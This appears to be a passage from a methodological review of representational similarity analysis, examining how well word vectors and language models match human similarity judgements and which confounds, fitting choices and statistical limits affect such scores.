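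A second test gives better evidence that the chosen dimensions carry relevant meaning. The researchers used the 60 best dimensions for each category to predict human ratings of 535 other words on 65 properties. The dimensions chosen for fruits and vegetables predicted taste best, while those chosen for professions best predicted social and cognitive properties. Random selection would be unlikely to produce such a sensible pattern.

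### Semantic projection

Semantic projection keeps only one direction, such as the line from small to large. Iordan and colleagues adapted this older, adjective-based method in *Context Matters*. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) drew the line for size from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge". The gap between two words' positions on this line is their distance in size.

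A dolphin and an alligator can be close together on the line for size and far apart on the line for danger, although there is only one cosine between their word vectors. The method doesn't use human ratings to place the line, so it can't overfit them, but the researchers have to choose suitable adjectives.

Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size, cities by cost and first names by gender. For each combination, 25 people rated the words, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with the words' positions on the line. The median correlation for GloVe was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. First names by gender had the highest, at 0.94. The method failed for cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors (−0.12). The ratings had a median split-half reliability of 0.94, so disagreement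 among raters can't explain most of the gap between GloVe and the ratings.

The method needs words from both ends of a scale to define the line. When the researchers projected the words onto the average of "large", "big" and "huge" alone, or onto the other end alone, the median correlation across all the features fell to 0.06. Subtracting "small" from "large" removes much of what the two words share, such as being common adjectives, and leaves mainly the difference in size.

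The failures may reflect what text leaves out or a poor choice of line. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models failed to recover the features tied to the senses and movement. This suggests that some gaps would remain however well a researcher chose the line. But semantic projection succeeded with many static vectors and features, and Hussain and colleagues found that regressions could recover many word norms from text vectors.

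### How fitting hides differences between models

Reweighting can also remove the differences that a researcher wants to measure. A second model of the four animals could contain the same information with the spreads reversed, so that size runs from 0 to 1 and danger from 0 to 4. Its unfitted correlation with the human judgements is 0.93, compared with −0.08 for the first model. After fitting, both models have the same correlation, 0.99, because the regression can turn either one into the other. The fitted scores therefore cannot show which model's original arrangement of the animals is closer to people's.

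In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used 20 vision models to measure how serious this problem is. They ran a model-recovery simulation, in which one model generates the data and the researcher checks whether the analysis identifies that model.

1. They fitted each model to about 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects, using a full matrix that could mix and stretch the dimensions freely.
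2. They picked one fitted model and drew artificial choices from it, with as much random variation as people's choices have.
3. They fitted all 20 original models to these artificial choices from scratch and tested their predictions on images left out of the fitting.
4. They counted the simulation as a success if the model that had produced the choices predicted them best.

With a few thousand triplets, the analysis identified the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. The rate was below 50% with 100,000 triplets and below 80% with 4.2 million. Many word studies have far less data than that.

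The errors were systematic, and one model often came out best when another had produced the data. Limiting every model to 500 dimensions, to equalise the number of fitted values, didn't help. Identification tended to fail for models whose geometry had changed a lot in the first fitting. That fitting moved all the models towards the same human geometry, and when a model had moved a long way, other models could predict its choices about as well as it could.

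Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but lowered the accuracy of the predictions. On the real human choices, the full matrix brought several models close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the full matrix, even though it was the worst of the tested methods at telling models apart.

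These percentages depend on the 20 models and come from images, so they can't be applied directly to word vectors. The problem should be similar, however, because word vectors also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions to adjust. In one respect the simulation was too easy, since the candidates always included the right model, which never happens in real studies.

### Regression or RSA

To compare models on single-word measurements, such as how quickly people recognise each word, researchers can also use regression to predict the measurements directly from the vectors, without computing distances. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested both approaches in simulations. In their main set-up, they generated responses to 200 items from a model with 20 features, then replaced five of the features to make a rival model. They repeated this 1,000 times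 and counted how often each method selected the original model.

| How the simulated responses arose | Which method chose better |
|---|---|
| Directly, as a weighted sum of features | Regression beat RSA with Pearson distance and Spearman's correlation, but not RSA with Pearson's correlation |
| From the items' geometry, in a straight-line relation | No significant difference |
| From the items' geometry, in an S-shaped relation | RSA with Pearson distance beat regression, but RSA with Euclidean distance did not |

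Neither RSA nor regression is better in general, and changing the distance or comparator within RSA can matter as much as switching to regression. In real data on how people recognise 4,026 words, every method ranked a model based on word frequency above one based on emotional features. The choice of method therefore matters least when one model is clearly better.

Gao and colleagues also tested reweighting on simulated brain scans. It improved the match on held-out data for both the right model and the wrong one, but did not consistently make the right one easier to identify. This agrees with Avitan and Golan's results, although the two studies simulated very different kinds of data. Plain regression from single words can't be used for similarity judgements, because each judgement concerns a pair. Reweighted RSA is the nearest equivalent, and as with regression, its main weakness is that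 a model with the wrong geometry can still fit well.

### What a fitted match adds

An unfitted score measures whether a model already gives properties the importance that people give them. A fitted score on left-out words measures whether the model contains information that reweighting its dimensions can bring out. If the unfitted score is low and the fitted score is high, the model probably has the information but weights it differently from people. If both are low, the model may lack the information, or there may be too few judgements to learn good weights. It is therefore best to report both scores, with the same words left out for every model.

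A fitted match is more convincing if the weights also predict something other than the judgements used to fit them. To test this, Peterson and colleagues applied their weights to new photographs and grouped the photographs by the resulting similarities. People then learned the groups by trial and error, and were more accurate when the groups were based on the reweighted similarities than on the original ones. The weights had therefore captured something about how people see these kinds of objects, beyond how they rate pairs.

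Zemla and Castro had less success with words. They used lists from 63 people who named as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds, and fitted weights to word2vec vectors so that similar words would tend to follow each other. The best weights identified the category of a new person's list 40.5% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance. But the unweighted vectors usually predicted Richie and Bhatia's similarity ratings better than the weighted ones did. Weighting improved the predictions modestly for fruit and made them much worse for vegetables. Which words come to mind next also depends on how common and typical they are, so the weights probably reflect the demands of the listing task as well as what the words mean.

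## What drives an RSA score

A property can affect an RSA score only if the words on the list differ in it. The choice of words therefore partly determines what the score measures, and a single property can account for most of the score.

### Broad categories

Animate and inanimate things differ in so many ways that this one division can dominate a similarity matrix. Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, built a matrix for 100 things, half of them animate, from lists of each thing's features, and split it into independent components. The largest component mainly separated animate from inanimate things and accounted for 81.1% of the variance. The next two mainly separated kinds of animals and kinds of inanimate things, and accounted for only 4.4% and 4.0%.

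If a model captures one component perfectly and nothing else, its correlation with the whole matrix is roughly the square root of that component's share. This gives 0.90 for the largest component and 0.21 for the next. A model could therefore capture exactly how kinds of animals differ and still score low, because it misses the difference between animals and tools.

Cox and colleagues tested this with simulated brain recordings. Each recording consisted of 24 measurements, 12 with information about the 100 things and 12 that were random. When the 12 informative measurements reflected only whether a thing was animate, the correlation stayed clearly positive at all 11 levels of noise. When they reflected only one of the smaller components, the correlation was weak and fell to zero as the noise increased. Including all three components gave less reliable results than including animacy alone,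 because each component then had only four measurements, too few to average out the noise. Dimensions of word vectors that are unrelated to people's judgements may have a similar effect to this noise.

Language models' vectors seem to capture broad categories better than finer distinctions. Shani and colleagues compared the cosine between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's input vectors, but below 0.15 for most models that read from left to right, whatever their size. The layers that best separated the categories were also poor at preserving typicality.

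When models rate the similarity of words, a good score can come mainly from pairs within a category rather than from broad differences between categories. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people and models such as GPT-4o rated pairs of words from four categories. The models that matched people best did so mainly on pairs from the same category, such as "cow" and "goat". They tended to rate mixed pairs, such as "cow" and "phone", close to zero, while people made finer distinctions among them. Researchers therefore have to score the two kinds of pairs separately to find out where a good score comes from.

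### Local and global agreement

Separating pairs by category requires someone to decide where the categories begin and end. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA uses the distances themselves. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, rank all the pairs by distance in each system, as Spearman's correlation does, and then give each pair a weight:

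$$r_W=\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here *u<sub>ij</sub>* and *v<sub>ij</sub>* are the ranks of the pair in the two matrices, and *ū* and *v̄* are their weighted averages. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary Spearman correlation. To focus on close pairs, Wu and Khosla use one of two kinds of weight. The simpler kind is 1 if either item is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in either system, and 0 if not. The other kind falls off smoothly with distance:

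$$W_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{D^A_{ij}+D^B_{ij}}{2\tau}\right)$$

where *τ* controls how quickly distant pairs lose their influence.

Wu and Khosla constructed two extreme cases with 20 points in five classes. The local scores in this table use the simpler weights.

| Constructed case | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement within each class, but classes in different places | 1.00 | 0.14 |
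| Classes in the same places, but members swapped within each class | −0.16 | 0.93 |

Two systems could agree perfectly about which cups, mugs and plates are most alike but disagree about whether crockery is closer to furniture or to food. Another two could agree on how the categories relate, but not at all on which items within a category are most alike. Ordinary RSA makes the second pair look almost identical.

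Real language models are closer to the second case. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, on 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections. The average score between two models was about 0.53 over all sentence pairs, 0.31 when they counted only each sentence's 2,000 nearest neighbours, and about 0.10 when they counted only the nearest 50.

Part of this drop comes from the measure. The simpler weights include a pair if it is close in either model, and a pair that is close in only one model pushes the correlation down. If the neighbours are also the closest pairs overall, the expected score for two unrelated matrices in a very small neighbourhood is about −0.6 rather than 0, so a score of 0.10 is well above that baseline. The smooth weights don't have this bias and still showed the drop, so models probably do agree less about close neighbours. But close pairs also vary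 less in distance, which tends to lower any correlation.

Another result suggests that models agree on more than broad topics. Within groups of 50 sentences that had the same meaning, the average RSA score was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for sentences with different meanings. It fell to 0.33 for sentences that shared only their grammatical form.

These comparisons are between models and use sentences, but the method needs only two matrices, so a researcher could use it to compare a model with people's judgements of words. Some pairs in a human matrix will be close only by chance, so the noise ceiling would have to use the same weights.

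### Concreteness in 40 German nouns

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* examines the effect of concreteness, which is how closely a word's meaning relates to sensory experience. "Table" is concrete and "justice" is abstract. The researchers used fastText vectors to sort German nouns from a book into 19 clusters, then took the cluster whose nouns varied most in concreteness. From it they chose 40 nouns:

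- eight concrete and eight abstract nouns, matched for frequency, length and spelling
- eight frequent and eight infrequent nouns, matched for concreteness, length and spelling
- eight nouns from the centre of the cluster.

Forty German speakers each judged 247 triplets in an odd-one-out task, together covering all 9,880 triplets once. They then rated the concreteness of every noun from 1 to 9. The differences between the nouns' average ratings formed a third matrix to compare with those of people and models. The models were fastText, word2vec, GPT-2 and two versions of BERT. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used only the input vectors, so the results are a poor measure of how well these models handle words.

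| Model | Score with people | Score with concreteness | Estimated score with people, holding concreteness constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The study marks correlations as low as 0.08 as significant, but the weakest correlations are less certain than they look because the cells share words and so aren't independent.

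People's odd-one-out choices also reflected concreteness, although nobody had asked them to consider it. The matrix of their choices correlated with the concreteness matrix at 0.53 after the researchers controlled for word frequency, length and spelling. With the same controls, all the models except GPT-2 were also significantly related to concreteness.

#### How much of the agreement comes from concreteness

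A partial correlation estimates how well two matrices would agree if a third property were held constant:

$$r_{HM\cdot C}=\frac{r_{HM}-r_{HC}\,r_{MC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HC}^2)(1-r_{MC}^2)}}$$

Here *H* is the human matrix, *M* the model's and *C* the matrix for the property. The study doesn't report this correlation between people and models, but the last column of the table estimates it from the study's other figures. For fastText, the product *r<sub>HC</sub>r<sub>MC</sub>* is 0.53 × 0.30, or 0.16, which is roughly what the score would be if concreteness were all that fastText and people had in common. The actual score is 0.51, and holding concreteness constant lowers it only to 0.43.

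The researchers instead removed concreteness from the word vectors. They used about 770 words to fit a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness *c<sub>i</sub>*, and subtracted the prediction from the vector of each of the 40 nouns:

$$v_i'=v_i-(a+b\,c_i)$$

where *a* and *b* are vectors found by the regression. They then built new matrices from what remained. The scores fell by 20.6% on average. Word2vec had the largest fall, at 26%, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or similarity of spelling had much smaller effects, and the significant ones were all below 7.6%.

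The results support only the first half of the study's conclusion that people and models "converge on the concreteness dimension, but not on other dimensions". On average, almost four fifths of the correlation remained after concreteness was removed, so people and models must have something else in common. Frequency, length and spelling have little to do with meaning, so their small effects don't rule out other shared dimensions of meaning.

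The choice of words also favoured concreteness as an influence on the score. The researchers looked for nouns that varied widely in concreteness, while keeping the matched nouns between five and nine letters long. They also took all 40 from one cluster, which reduced other differences in meaning. Concreteness might matter much less on an ordinary list of nouns, or more on a list that mixed tools with virtues.

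Concreteness is also hard to distinguish from imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind. The two correlated at 0.93 across the 40 nouns. Removing imageability lowered the scores less than removing concreteness did, but 40 words are too few to separate two such similar properties with confidence.

On the other hand, the removal of concreteness may have been incomplete, because it used automatically generated ratings, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' own, and could remove only a linear relation. The true effect could therefore be larger than 20.6%. But partial correlations based on the participants' own ratings imply reductions of only 9% to 23%. Concreteness seems to be a real source of agreement on this list, but probably not the main one.

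### Different properties, similar geometry

Two systems can also get a high RSA score while responding to different properties, if those properties are correlated across the items. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. In their simplest example, one system compares points by distance and another by angle. If the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and in different directions, so both systems separate them and the two matrices are highly correlated. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still far apart but in the same direction, so only the first system separates them and the correlation is low.

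They then produced the effect in image-recognition networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs and ships, and another on photographs with a single pixel added in a position that identified the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to use only the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and little better than chance without it. Yet when the photographs contained the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two networks trained normally. When the distances between pixel positions didn't match those between categories in the first network, the score was much lower.

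Dujmović and colleagues produced this match deliberately, by using the first network's geometry to place the pixels. Their last experiment is more worrying because it used much less information. They added pixels to photographs from six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects, and chose the positions by hand to follow the category hierarchy. For example, the positions for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. With random positions, the match was significantly worse. Any property that follows the same hierarchy could therefore produce a similar score.

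Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments show that the mimic effect can happen, but not that it explains any published result. Photographs also offer more opportunities for the effect than words do, because a network can use any pattern of pixels. But word lists have hierarchies too, and the properties of words are often correlated.

Chinese characters for similar things sometimes share a component, as those for "cat", "dog", "wolf" and "fox" do. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Representational similarity analysis reveals task-dependent semantic influence*, compared 45 Chinese words and found a correlation of 0.11 between how similar two words' written components were and whether the words named the same kind of thing. A model that compared only these components would therefore agree slightly with people who sorted the words by kind. Properties that follow the categories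 more closely, such as the topics of the texts in which words appear, could produce a much higher score.

### Properties that take up more of the space

A model can also use two properties equally well but represent one of them much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. The networks had to output the value of one entry, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. They learned to do both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in their internal vectors.

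Lampinen and colleagues found that training a network on the hard property first narrowed its gap with the easy property, but the easy one still took up more variance. Properties present in only 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, even though the networks learned both.

This balance affects RSA scores. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of properties. Two networks that both computed hard properties looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine and Euclidean distance gave similar results.

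Properties that are easy to learn don't always dominate a model's representations. In one set of experiments, a common type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster. In models trained on simple English sentences, sentence structure dominated at an earlier stage. Close to the output, these models represented which noun played a given role much more strongly than whether that noun was singular or plural.

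If word vectors have similar biases, common distinctions that are easy to learn from text will dominate the cosines, and subtler ones will contribute little even if the model uses them. This would help explain why reweighting can raise RSA scores so much. It is still a conjecture, because the networks in these experiments had to report a fixed set of properties, and word vectors are not trained that way. *Representation biases* (2025) also points out that the easy properties do affect what a network does, and that networks look similar partly because some of their computations are similar.

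### Separating one property from another

#### Partial correlation

Wang and colleagues' study used 45 words, five for each combination of three kinds of thing (people, objects and places) and three themes (school, medicine and sport). "Teacher" and "doctor" are of the same kind, while "teacher" and "classroom" share a theme. People rated how far apart the words were in meaning, and their ratings correlated with word2vec at 0.44. The study reports how both the ratings and word2vec relate to kind, theme and how often words occur near each other, so readers can calculate partial correlations for each.

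| Held constant | Correlation between ratings and word2vec |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 |
| Kind of thing | 0.48 |
| Occurring near each other in text | 0.34 |
| Theme | 0.09 |

Nearly all the agreement between word2vec and the ratings comes from theme. Holding kind constant slightly raises the correlation, because word2vec correlated with kind (0.42) while the ratings hardly did (0.02). The raters judged mostly by theme, with a correlation of 0.80 between their ratings and the theme matrix. That left little else for word2vec to predict, so the result doesn't show that word2vec captures only theme.

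Partial correlation can control only for properties that someone has measured, and measurement error weakens the control. Suppose the human and model matrices are related only through concreteness, and each correlates 0.7 with it. Their correlation with each other is then 0.49. If the concreteness matrix has a reliability of 0.8, its measured correlation with each of them is only 0.63, and the partial correlation is 0.16 instead of 0. A small positive partial correlation may therefore come from imperfect control.

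Controlling for too many other models is also a problem. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* compares several models of word meaning with brain recordings, controlling each for all the others. In people without aphasia, the average partial correlation was 0.05 for word2vec and −0.03 for GloVe. The two models learn much the same things from text, so controlling one for the other removes most of what both capture. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reduces this problem by controlling for one rival model at a time.

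#### Removing a property from the vectors

Removing a property, as the German study did, changes the model itself, so a researcher can compare the matrices before and after. But regression also removes anything else that correlates with the property across the words used for fitting, so removing concreteness must have removed much of imageability too. The vectors may also still contain the property in a nonlinear form that the regression misses. Removing other properties in the same way, as the study also did, helps show how large a drop in the score the procedure causes in general.

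#### Choosing words that keep properties apart

Both methods work best when the properties are not correlated across the items. In an ordinary list, things that look alike are often alike in other ways, as a horse and a donkey are. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* (Martin, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) used 40 object names chosen to avoid this. A hairdryer, for example, looks like a gun but has more in common with a comb. One group of 1,185 people rated how similar the objects look, and another group of 1,600 listed their other features. The two resulting matrices were almost unrelated, with a tau-a of 0.01.

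Martin and colleagues used this list to test word2vec against each kind of similarity separately. Word2vec had a tau-a of 0.11 with the listed features and 0.04 with appearance. Both correlations were significant, so word2vec may also reflect how things look. They give the example of "gun" and "hairdryer", which had a cosine of 0.16 although people listed no shared features for them. This pair is weak evidence by itself, because Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.13 between random words in word2vec.

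A word list can keep only a few properties uncorrelated, and each additional one makes suitable words harder to find. The words that remain may also be unusual, so a model's score on them may not apply to ordinary vocabulary. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on several sets of items and including items for which rival models make different predictions. Researchers could, for example, choose word pairs that are close together in one model and far apart in another, then ask people to judge them.

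#### Scoring within categories

Scoring each category separately removes the effect of broad divisions without having to model them. But it leaves few pairs and small differences, so the scores are noisier and need their own noise ceiling. A low score within categories may reflect this noise rather than a lack of fine structure in the model. Categories also have subdivisions, so a model could do well on animals just by separating birds from mammals.

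Another approach is to check whether individual items match. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), a study of images, aligns the human and model geometries without using the labels. Each object aligns with its own counterpart if the fine structure agrees, but only with some member of the right category if just the broad structure agrees.

Cox and colleagues suggest scoring each component of the human matrix separately. They use regression to predict where each item lies on a component, then test the predictions on items left out of the fitting, first all together and then within the animate and inanimate groups. In their simulations, this correctly showed which components each system encoded. In brain recordings from ten patients, they found finer distinctions that an earlier RSA had missed. A researcher could apply the same regression to word vectors.

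## What agreement shows about what a model represents

Researchers often treat a high RSA score as evidence that a model represents words' meanings as people do. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model's dissimilarity matrix correlates with the human one.
2. The human matrix reflects how people represent the words' meanings.
3. If two systems have matching geometries, they represent the same things.
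4. So the model represents what people represent.

Significance tests and noise ceilings can establish that a model's similarity matrix correlates with the human one. But a correlation of 0.7 does not mean that the two matrices match, and models with that score can differ greatly from one another. The human matrix is built from people's answers to a task, which may be an imperfect guide to the representations behind them. Even systems with similar geometries may use them differently.

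### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

Suppose that two models each correlate at 0.7 with the same human matrix. To find how different the models can be, write the cells of each matrix as a list and standardise it to have a mean of 0 and a length of 1, so that multiplying two lists cell by cell and adding up gives their Pearson correlation. Call the human list *h* and the models' lists *a* and *b*. Each model's list then splits into a part that follows the human list and a remainder:

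$$a=r_a h+\sqrt{1-r_a^2}\,e_a\qquad b=r_b h+\sqrt{1-r_b^2}\,e_b$$

Here *r<sub>a</sub>* and *r<sub>b</sub>* are the two RSA scores, and the remainders *e<sub>a</sub>* and *e<sub>b</sub>* are standardised lists that don't correlate with *h*. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(a,b)=r_a r_b+\sqrt{(1-r_a^2)(1-r_b^2)}\;(e_a\cdot e_b)$$

The last term, *e<sub>a</sub>* · *e<sub>b</sub>*, is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1. If both models score 0.7, the correlation between them can be anywhere from 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 to 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. Spearman's correlation has the same limits because it is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks.

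| Each model's score with people | Lowest possible correlation between the models | Correlation if their remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

For example, suppose people's judgements depend equally on whether two words name the same kind of thing, like "teacher" and "doctor", and whether they share a theme, like "teacher" and "classroom", and that kind and theme are uncorrelated across the word pairs. A model that records only kind and a model that records only theme will each have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with people's judgements. Their correlation with each other will be 0.

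Word vectors can produce any of these cases if they have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Any pattern of similarities can be shrunk by a common factor until the values are close enough to zero that some set of vectors has exactly those cosines. The shrinking doesn't affect the correlation.

Noise in the human data narrows the range a little. If the noise ceiling is 0.93, a score of 0.7 implies a correlation of about 0.75 with a noise-free human matrix. The lowest possible correlation between the two models is then 0.13.

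### How much real word spaces differ

The formula gives the range of possible agreement between models, but not how likely each value is. Real models learn from similar texts, so they may agree with each other much more than their scores against human judgements require.

In 2022, researchers compared 27 semantic spaces, including PPMI count models, GloVe, word2vec, fastText and three sets of vectors from BERT. They trained all the static models on the same collection of web pages and Wikipedia articles. They drew samples of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of about 345,000 and calculated the Spearman correlation between the cosine matrices of each pair of spaces.

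| Words compared | Mean correlation between two spaces |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the whole vocabulary | 0.15 |
| The 1,000 most frequent words | 0.44 |
| Other words with more than 500 occurrences | 0.20 |
| Words with 100 to 500 occurrences | 0.17 |

Some of this disagreement came from models that also matched human ratings poorly. One of them, a topic model, gave 88% of its vocabulary the same vector. But models that matched people about equally well also differed. Vectors from BERT's last four layers scored 0.55 on SimLex-999, at least as high as the best static model, yet they were only moderately correlated with a few of the static spaces. GloVe and the count models compressed by singular value decomposition did not differ significantly in how well they matched similarity or relatedness ratings, and their spaces were very close for frequent words but not for rare ones.

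Published lists of human ratings consist mostly of common words, on which the spaces agreed best. The average of 0.15 therefore exaggerates how much the models differ on words that people have rated. For the same reason, equal scores on these lists are poor evidence that two models treat the rest of the vocabulary alike.

*The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* reports more agreement among four spaces, two PPMI count models and two word2vec models, trained on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each word has a separate vector for each grammatical relation, so one vector for "cup" might reflect only the words joined to it by "and" or "or". The study compares the vectors with each other and with people's similarity ratings from WordSim-353.

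| Context words | The four models' scores with people | Mean agreement between count and word2vec spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Words that follow it in a list, as in "cups and saucers" | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Nouns that it modifies, as "tea" does in "cup of tea" | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Conjunctions, such as "and" | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Determiners, such as "the" and "this" | −0.08 to 0.22 | −0.03 |

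When the only context words are determiners, the vectors contain almost nothing about meaning, and the different methods arrange the words in unrelated ways. With words from lists as context, the models have similar human scores and nearly the same geometry. Scores of 0.50 and 0.57 would have allowed a correlation as low as −0.43 between two models. If the models had nothing in common beyond their match with people, it would be about 0.28. The actual figure of 0.91 suggests that the models share a great deal that people's ratings don't reflect. (The comparison is rough, because the human scores come from about 120 rated pairs and the agreement between models from 200 frequent words.)

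Two models that match human judgements equally well can therefore have very similar or very different geometries. Similar geometries seem more likely when the words are common and the models were trained on the same text. But this similarity comes largely from the shared text, so agreement between models is not in itself evidence that they resemble people.

### Whether judgements reveal internal geometry

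The next step of the argument is that the human matrix reflects how people represent meaning. One difficulty is that people's answers depend on the question they are asked. Several standard lists mainly measure association, as Hill and colleagues concluded, so a model can match them without representing what kinds of things the words name.

A deeper difficulty is that researchers can't see the representations behind people's answers. They can inspect those of open language models, so they can test how much a model's judgements reveal about its internal geometry. Schiekiera and colleagues ran this test on eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using two tasks and 5,000 nouns.

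In the forced-choice task, the researchers gave a model a noun with 16 others, and it picked the two most closely related to that noun. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared once with every other noun. In free association, the model responded to each noun 126 times, with five words each time. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they had similar profiles of answers, then compared these similarities with the cosines between the model's internal vectors.

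| Compared with a model's internal vectors | Mean RSA score |
|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' internal vectors | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| fastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's internal geometry was much closer to that of other models than to the geometry of its own answers. The relation between answers and internal vectors also depended on the task. If the researchers had collected only free associations, they would have found a much weaker relation in the same eight models.

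These scores are averages over all the layers and several ways of presenting the word, some of which worked better than others, so they understate the best match. In the free association task, the model could answer with any word, so the profiles of two nouns often had few words in common, which made their similarity noisy. The gap between the tasks was largest for abstract categories such as thoughts and feelings, at about 0.30, and smaller for plants, animals and food, at about 0.13. The match with forced choice rose with word frequency, from 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most frequent third.

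Close neighbours matched less well. Of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in a model's internal space, only 20% were also among the five nearest according to its forced choices. The figure was 51% for the average of the other models.

Schiekiera and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers show anything specific to that model. They used fastText, BERT and the other models' internal vectors in a regression to predict the cosines between the model's own internal vectors for pairs of new nouns. Adding the model's forced choices raised the share of variance explained by only 0.022 on average, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.002. The gain from forced choices was much larger in some cases, such as 0.159 for one Gemma model when its vectors were averages over many sentences. But the answers mostly showed features of a model's geometry that other language models shared.

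People's judgements may be more or less closely tied to their internal representations than language models' are, but these results are a reason not to assume that the tie is close. If the human matrix correlated at 0.43 with the geometry of people's internal representations, then by the same formula as before, a model that scored 0.7 with the judgements could have any correlation from −0.34 to 0.95 with that internal geometry. It is safer to describe the human matrix as the geometry of people's judgements in a particular task. Researchers who claim only that a model matches those judgements don't need to assume anything about internal representations.

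### The same behaviour from different geometries

The third step, from matching geometry to matching content, does not necessarily follow. Two systems can arrange words alike because they respond to different but correlated properties, as in the mimic effect, or partly because both respond to a single property, such as concreteness. Less obviously, a system's geometry also does not establish what the system does.

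Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this gap in two-layer networks that only multiply and add and are simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer turns an input into a hidden vector, and the second turns the hidden vector into an output. As Carrington and colleagues found with static word vectors, the hidden space can stretch more in some directions than in others. This changes the distances between hidden vectors but not the outputs, as long as the second layer compensates.

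The two animal models from the discussion of reweighting could be two versions of one such network. In the first, size runs from 0 to 4 and danger from 0 to 1. If the second layer adds the two numbers, the outputs for "rabbit", "snake", "cow" and "tiger" are 0, 1, 4 and 5. Dividing size by 4 and multiplying danger by 4 gives the second model, which had an RSA score of 0.93, compared with −0.08 for the first. If the second layer multiplies size by 4 and danger by ¼ before adding, the outputs are still 0, 1, 4 and 5.

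A model's outputs can also change while its RSA score stays the same. If the second layer subtracts danger instead of adding it, the outputs become 0, −1, 4 and 3, but the hidden vectors don't change, so neither does their RSA score.

Braun and colleagues demonstrated this freedom with a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They rearranged its hidden vectors into the shape of an elephant without changing its answers. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. Its hidden activity for 1,024 images came to resemble a picture of two elephants, but the network still gave every training image the same label.

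They also examined what might force a network to adopt a particular geometry. Good performance on new data doesn't do so, and neither does resistance to noise in the input. Resistance to noise in the network's own weights does. An error in a second-layer weight does more damage when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and an error in a first-layer weight does more damage when the second layer amplifies it. The best network therefore keeps both hidden activity and second-layer weights small. For a single dimension with total activity *A* and second-layer weights of total size *B*, stretching by a factor *k* gives a cost proportional to

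$$k^2A^2+\frac{B^2}{k^2}$$

which is lowest when *k*² = *B*/*A*. Only one amount of stretching is best, so the geometry is no longer arbitrary. In the full linear network, the training data then determine all the similarities between hidden vectors.

This matters for real models because ordinary training tends to favour small weights, which may rule out most of the strange geometries. The exact results cover all possible solutions of a linear network, but don't show which solutions a large language model learns. They show that two systems can behave the same way without having similar geometries, and that an RSA score alone can't establish what a system does.

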